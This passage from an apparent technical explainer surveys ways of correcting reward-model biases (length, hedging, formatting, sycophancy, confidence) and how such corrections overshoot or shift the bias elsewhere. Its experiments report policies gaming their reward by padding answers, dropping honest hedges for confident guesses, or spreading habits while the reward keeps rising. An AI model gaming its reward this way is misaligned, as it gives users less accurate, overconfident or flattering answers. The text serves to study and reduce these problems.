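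If longer answers really are better on average, a quality score with no correlation with length must underrate some good long answers or overrate some bad short ones. Removing the correlation works best for features that, unlike length, have little to do with quality.

### Editing a finished reward model

The crudest edit subtracts a fixed amount for each character. Shinoda and colleagues tested a penalty of 0.001 points per character, which lowers the score by one point for every 1,000 extra characters. They also tested length calibration, a 2024 method that estimates how the average score changes with length and subtracts that estimate from each answer's score. Both methods use only the scores and the lengths, and can correct only for length.

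Their own method, CIRM, changes the activity of neurons inside the reward model. It uses 500 examples to find the neurons whose activity rises or falls most consistently with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, or the overlap in wording between answer and prompt. When the reward model scores a new answer, CIRM sets each of those neurons to its median activity. This is meant to estimate what the score would be if all answers were alike in these respects. The edit affected 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, the 2-billion-parameter reward model described earlier, and under 0.1% of those in FsfairX.

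The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, where the correct answer is the more polished one in the easy comparisons and the plainer one in the hard ones.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
| GRM, length penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% |
| GRM, length calibration | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| GRM, CIRM | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% |
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
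| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| FsfairX, length calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |

CIRM avoids the large losses on easy comparisons mainly because it changes little. On hard comparisons, it gained two points with GRM and lost almost one with FsfairX. Policies trained with DPO on its labels did somewhat better on AlpacaEval. For a Llama policy, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.5% to 41.9% with GRM and from 37.8% to 39.5% with FsfairX. But with FsfairX, the higher-scoring answer had more bold text in 68.3% of the newly labelled pairs, up from 67.1% without CIRM, so a weaker preference for bold doesn't explain that policy's improvement.

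Fein and colleagues remove a direction from the reward model's hidden state, the list of numbers from which it computes the score. To find the direction for hedging, they feed the model many answers with a hedge and the same answers without one. They subtract the average hidden state of the plain answers from that of the hedged answers, and scale the result to length one. Call it $p$. For each new answer with hidden state $h$, they then compute

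$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and is normally 1. The product $p^\top h$ measures how much of the direction the answer contains, and the formula takes that much away. If the score is linear, $r = w^\top h + b$, the edit changes it to

$$r_{\text{new}} = r - \alpha\,(w^\top p)(p^\top h).$$

So the edit has no effect if the score doesn't depend on the direction. Suppose $w^\top p$ is 0.4, and a long answer has 5 units of the length direction and a short one has 2. Removing the direction takes 2.0 points from the long answer and 0.8 from the short one, so the long answer's lead shrinks by 1.2 points.

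After the edit for hedging, all five reward models tended to choose the direct answer on questions they had ranked correctly and the hedged answer on questions they had ranked incorrectly, which is much closer to the target for hedged answers than their original scores were. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%, and fell to 69.3% when the edit removed length. Fein and colleagues accept any loss that is reliably below five points. This limit is generous, since they report that about five points separate the top five models on that benchmark.

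They also tested the length edit in best-of-64 selection. It improved the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval for four of the five reward models, and raised average accuracy on school mathematics from 62.1% to 62.8%. For AlpacaEval they found a new direction using AlpacaEval prompts, because one found from mathematics problems may not suit open-ended requests. The method failed on sycophancy, because no edit they tried reduced agreement with users' wrong answers without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other loss.

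BiasReducer, from Liu and colleagues, changes the final weights $w$ and leaves the hidden state alone:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C}\,C.$$

(The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) If $C$ points in the same direction as $p$ and $\lambda$ equals $\alpha$, this gives the same scores as the projection. Liu and colleagues choose the direction, the strength and the features differently. They train a small network to represent length, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and other attributes, using both natural differences between answers and deliberate rewrites. $C$ is then the direction in which the hidden state varies with one attribute. For each attribute, they choose the strength that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out pairs within a set limit.

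For a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with them and how much each edit would change the scores. It can then combine up to four edits. The method requires no labels, and with 200 examples from each part of a dataset, it made the same choice as with the full data in 97% of trials.

| Average accuracy of five reward models | Original | Best retraining method tested | BiasReducer |
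|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena votes for the shorter answer | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The gains of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points are large for such a simple edit, but the first two rows don't show that the corrected models are better overall. Both tests contain only comparisons in which the plainer or shorter answer should win, so subtracting enough points for length would raise both scores. Length calibration raised FsfairX's hard score by 30 points while its easy score fell by 29.

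The training results are more reassuring. Liu and colleagues trained two small policies on the original and edited versions of RM-Mistral-7B and had Claude Sonnet 5 grade their answers.

| Policy and reward | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary length | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen, original reward | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen, edited reward | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
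| Llama, before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama, original reward | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama, edited reward | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Using the edited reward led to shorter answers that were judged equal or better in quality. Neither measure covers how confident the answers sounded.

### Adding penalties while the policy trains

The remaining option is to leave the reward model alone and respond to what the policy does. Baldo and colleagues call their version Dynalize. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers with their scores, looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour, and can propose one new penalty. A smaller model then checks every answer against the current list. The policy's reward is

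$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties that apply}).$$

A penalty stays on the list until none of the sampled answers triggers it. The run on the counselling task produced 20 penalties in total, for habits such as asking several questions at once.

| | Reward model alone, best / step 200 | Dynalize, best / step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling (MindEval) | 3.69 / 3.37 | 3.92 / 3.80 |
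| Short stories (EQ-Bench) | 58.9 / 54.8 | 62.1 / 60.5 |

On both tasks, Dynalize finished above the ordinary run's best point, so stopping ordinary training at that point would still have given a worse result. The reward model's score ended lower under Dynalize (0.92 against 1.00 for counselling), as expected if the ordinary run's extra score came from bad habits.

The main drawbacks are that a judge has to run on every answer and that a habit has to appear before it can be penalized. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose just as it had in the ordinary run until a penalty for that opening was added. The quality of the penalties also depends on the models that write and apply them. If the model proposing penalties were biased against hedges, it could add one for honest uncertainty, so a person should read the list of penalties.

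### Corrections that go too far

Length calibration overcorrected FsfairX. Before the correction, the model was far more accurate when the correct answer was the polished one. Afterwards, it was 20 points more accurate when the correct answer was the plain one, so its preference had reversed. Its overall accuracy was 71.3% both times, so a developer who checked only that number would have missed the reversal.

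Fein and colleagues found signs of the same thing in reward models whose developers had tried to remove a length preference during training. They had a Llama model attempt each of a set of school mathematics problems 100 times. For each problem, they kept one wrong solution, averaging 184 words, and one correct solution, averaging 171. The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether it sees the original or the expanded version.

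DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length but usually chose the correct one when it was long, showing the familiar preference for length. Several of the newer models instead chose the correct solution less often when it was verbose, preferring shorter wrong answers to some correct ones. Removing the length direction significantly narrowed the accuracy gap for both kinds of model.

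A reward model can reasonably penalize padding, since readers in the paired-edit study usually preferred the shorter version too. The penalty becomes a fault when it outweighs correctness. The size of the problem is somewhat uncertain because a small model wrote the experiment's expansions and may have added mistakes that deserved a lower score. Fein and colleagues attribute the problem to training data that developers curated to reduce the preference for length. This explanation fits the results, but confirming it would require training the same reward model with and without the curation.

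Some overshoot comes from correcting a preference that needed no correction. Readers and reward models already chose lists at about the same rate, and when Bharadwaj and colleagues applied counterfactual augmentation to lists, miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. Reward models already chose sycophantic responses slightly less often than readers did, and augmentation raised miscalibration for sycophancy from 40.6% to 44.4%.

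A correction can also be too strong even when it has the right target. Fein and colleagues varied how strongly they removed the directions for stated confidence, and measured how well the confidence level each reward model favoured tracked whether that model had the right answer.

| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
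| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

Removing the full direction doubled the correlation for one model and cut it by more than half for the other two. Those two already used confidence fairly sensibly, and the edit removed that sensible use too. The strength of the edit has to be tuned for each reward model, on examples kept out of the final check.

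### Corrections that ignore the prompt

The right length depends on the request, but many corrections apply the same length adjustment to every prompt. Suppose a reward model gives 3 points each to two essays of 400 and 500 words written for one prompt, and 1 point each to two factual answers of 20 and 40 words written for another. It doesn't favor longer or shorter answers on either prompt, but score rises steeply with length across all four because the essays happen to score higher. A straight-line calibration would subtract about 0.46 points per 100 words, so the 500-word essay would score lower than the 400-word one for no good reason.

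Lamparth and colleagues found this pattern when they retested length calibration on five reward models. When all answers to AlpacaEval prompts were pooled, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n selection and policy training compare answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts is the one that matters. After the correction, that correlation was negative for all four newer reward models and stronger than before for three of them. On mathematics problems, it was positive for all five models and stronger than before for most. Accuracy in best-of-n selection on those problems fell by 3.6 points for one reward model.

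The edit by Fein and colleagues did better in these tests, but it has a related weakness. On RewardBench 2, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores already correlated with length at 0.27. Removing the length direction that Fein and colleagues had found on mathematics problems raised the correlation to 0.31. That may be the right change for a model that penalises long correct solutions, but it strengthens an existing general preference for length.

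Fein and colleagues also cite Bu and colleagues (2025), who observed that methods for separating length from quality often overcorrect and give poor results downstream. This can easily happen with prompts that call for long answers. For example, a correction fitted to short factual questions will tend to lower the score of a full answer to "Explain the causes of the First World War", even if the user asked for 800 words.

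### When the problem moves

A correction can work as intended on one feature and still leave the policy with a different bias. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They define it by comparing two policies that start from the same model, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. The definition depends on whether true quality changed and whether the policies differ in any other feature that has no bearing on quality.

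| True quality after the correction | Other style features unchanged | Another style feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Improvement with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

(A fall in some other style feature counts as a change too, so a developer should look at the direction before worrying.)

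Substitution happens only if the reward model still favours another style feature and that feature is correlated with the corrected one. A small example shows why the correlation depends on the policy. Suppose the original reward model adds one point for a long answer and one for a confident tone, and the correction removes the point for length. In one starting policy, half of the answers are long, half are confident, and length and tone are unrelated. In another, half of the answers are long and hedged, and the other half are short and confident. With $\beta = 1$, the formula for training with a penalty gives the following.

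| Starting policy | Confident answers: original reward | Confident answers: corrected reward | Long answers: original reward | Long answers: corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and tone unrelated | 73% | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| Long answers hedge | 50% | 73% | 50% | 27% |

With the first policy, the correction has no side effect. With the other, the point for length had been limiting the effect of the point for confidence, so removing it makes confident answers more common. The reward model and the correction are identical in both rows, so a developer who examined only the reward model could not predict which result they would get.

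Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting policies for which a fixed test set gives identical results but training leads to different outcomes: a success, an improvement with a side effect, a substitution and an overcorrection. The result covers any score computed on the fixed set, including accuracy on RewardBench or RM-Bench, and holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in it. They also prove that the developer can distinguish the outcomes by measuring quality and the other features in the answers of the two trained policies. This proof assumes that the developer can measure true quality and has listed the relevant features, neither of which is easy in practice.

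Their main experiment used a Llama policy with 3 billion parameters and Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens and trained the policy with GRPO, using four random seeds for each of three values of $\lambda$.

| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
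| How often a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the damage. One likely reason is that hedges add length, so dropping a ten-token hedge gains 0.8 points at $\lambda = 8$. The reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B, made this worse, because it was one of the two models that chose a direct wrong answer over a hedged one 95% of the time.

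The 15-point fall in accuracy is more worrying than the small rise in confidence, and the experiment doesn't fully explain it. The policy may have replaced careful answers with confident guesses, or the penalty may have left it too little room to work out an answer. A run that penalised length but exempted hedges would help distinguish these explanations. The penalty was also severe, and a milder one might have done less harm.

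Other pairs of features are also correlated, so penalising one could increase the other. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers by eight language models to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the author's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so penalising length could plausibly encourage flattery. However, sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training experiment, so a correlation between two features doesn't guarantee that a model will substitute one for the other.

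There is also a hint of substitution in Shinoda and colleagues' results. When they used GRM to label training data for a Gemma policy, the policy's answers contained 0.50 exclamation marks on average. This average rose to 0.66 with the length penalty and 0.62 with length calibration. There was no such rise with FsfairX, so the increase may be due to chance.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none reported enough to rule out substitution. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting. Another twelve showed that a policy improved but didn't report what happened to the other features. None measured the trained policy's confidence, the feature that changed in Lamparth and colleagues' own experiment.

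Retraining on the policy's recurring faults covers many features together, so it might avoid the problem. Baldo and colleagues tried this with the counselling reward model. For the preferred answers, they took replies that triggered no penalty and scored in the top quarter. They paired each with a reply to the same conversation that triggered at least one penalty. This added about 15,000 pairs to the roughly 30,000 existing ones.

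The retrained reward model was about as accurate on the test set as the original (78.61% against 78.48%). A policy trained on it again improved on the benchmark and then got worse while its reward kept rising. Dynalize found mostly different habits in this run than in the original one.

A language model wrote both lists of habits, and two runs with the same reward model would probably produce somewhat different lists. A run on whole conversations with the original reward model found only some of the same habits. The preferred answers also had to score well with the original reward model, so the new pairs may have reinforced whatever else it favoured. A fairer test would have psychologists choose the preferred answers. Still, 15,000 targeted pairs didn't make the reward model safe to optimise against, and accuracy on the test set didn't reveal the problem.

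### An acceptance test

A developer should write down the pass marks before correcting a reward model, and keep the test examples out of the data used for the correction. If GPT-4o wrote the edits used to train the correction, another model should write the edits used to test it. The test edits should also use different wording, because a reward model that has learned not to penalise "I'm not entirely sure, but" may still penalise "as far as I know".

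| Test | What to compare | Reason to reject the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Paired edits on the corrected feature | Skew, miscalibration and average score gap, before and after | Miscalibration hasn't fallen, or the skew has passed the target |
| Paired edits on related features | The same figures for tone, hedges, lists, citations and flattery | A new preference, or an old one that has grown |
| Hard, normal and easy pairs | Accuracy in each group | Hard accuracy rises only because easy accuracy falls |
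| Prompts that request the feature | How often the answer that follows the request wins | Fewer wins than before |
| Answers from a newly trained policy | Quality and all the features above | Quality falls, or another habit spreads |

The paired edits should include both prompts where the feature helps and prompts where it doesn't, because a correction that ignores the prompt can be right on average but wrong for each kind.

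A correction can still cause problems even if the reward model's dependence on related features doesn't change. Lamparth and colleagues show that the simplest kind of linear correction leaves the measured dependence on every other feature exactly the same on the test set. The size of the remaining preferences is more useful to know, because a policy could exploit those instead. If a reward model still subtracts three points for every hedge after a length correction, the developer should expect the policy to exploit that preference and may want to correct both together.

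Measuring accuracy takes far more than 100 pairs. If a correction changes the reward model's choice on 10% of pairs, and about as many choices become right as become wrong, the measured change in accuracy has a margin of error of about six percentage points with 100 pairs and two with 1,000.

It is easy to test whether a corrected reward model still favors answers that follow explicit requests about the feature. After a length correction, the prompts might ask for an 800-word essay, a two-sentence summary and a complete list of side effects. For each prompt, the answer that does what the user asked should score higher than one that doesn't, provided the two are equally accurate.

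In the last test, which is the most expensive and the hardest to replace, the developer trains one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one, using the same starting model and several random seeds. At a minimum, the developer compares the two rewards in best-of-n selection. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating the test with a starting model from a different family, since a correction can succeed with one policy and fail with another.

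The comparison has to account for the scale of the scores. If a correction halves the differences between scores, training with the same $\beta$ has about the same effect as doubling $\beta$ with the original differences. The policy then stays closer to the starting model, and an unwanted style may seem corrected only for that reason. Comparing policies at a similar distance from the starting model avoids this mistake.

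The developer then takes new answers from both policies and measures their quality with an answer key or expert readers. The developer should also rerun the paired edits on these answers, because the edits may change the reward model's scores differently than they did on the older ones. A program should search for words and openings that have become common, since a list of known features would miss unexpected ones such as "galactic".

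If a correction fails this last test, the developer may still be able to use it by halving its strength, correcting a second feature alongside it, or adding penalties during training. The developer then has to repeat all the tests, because a change that makes the policy's answers less confident can easily make them longer again.
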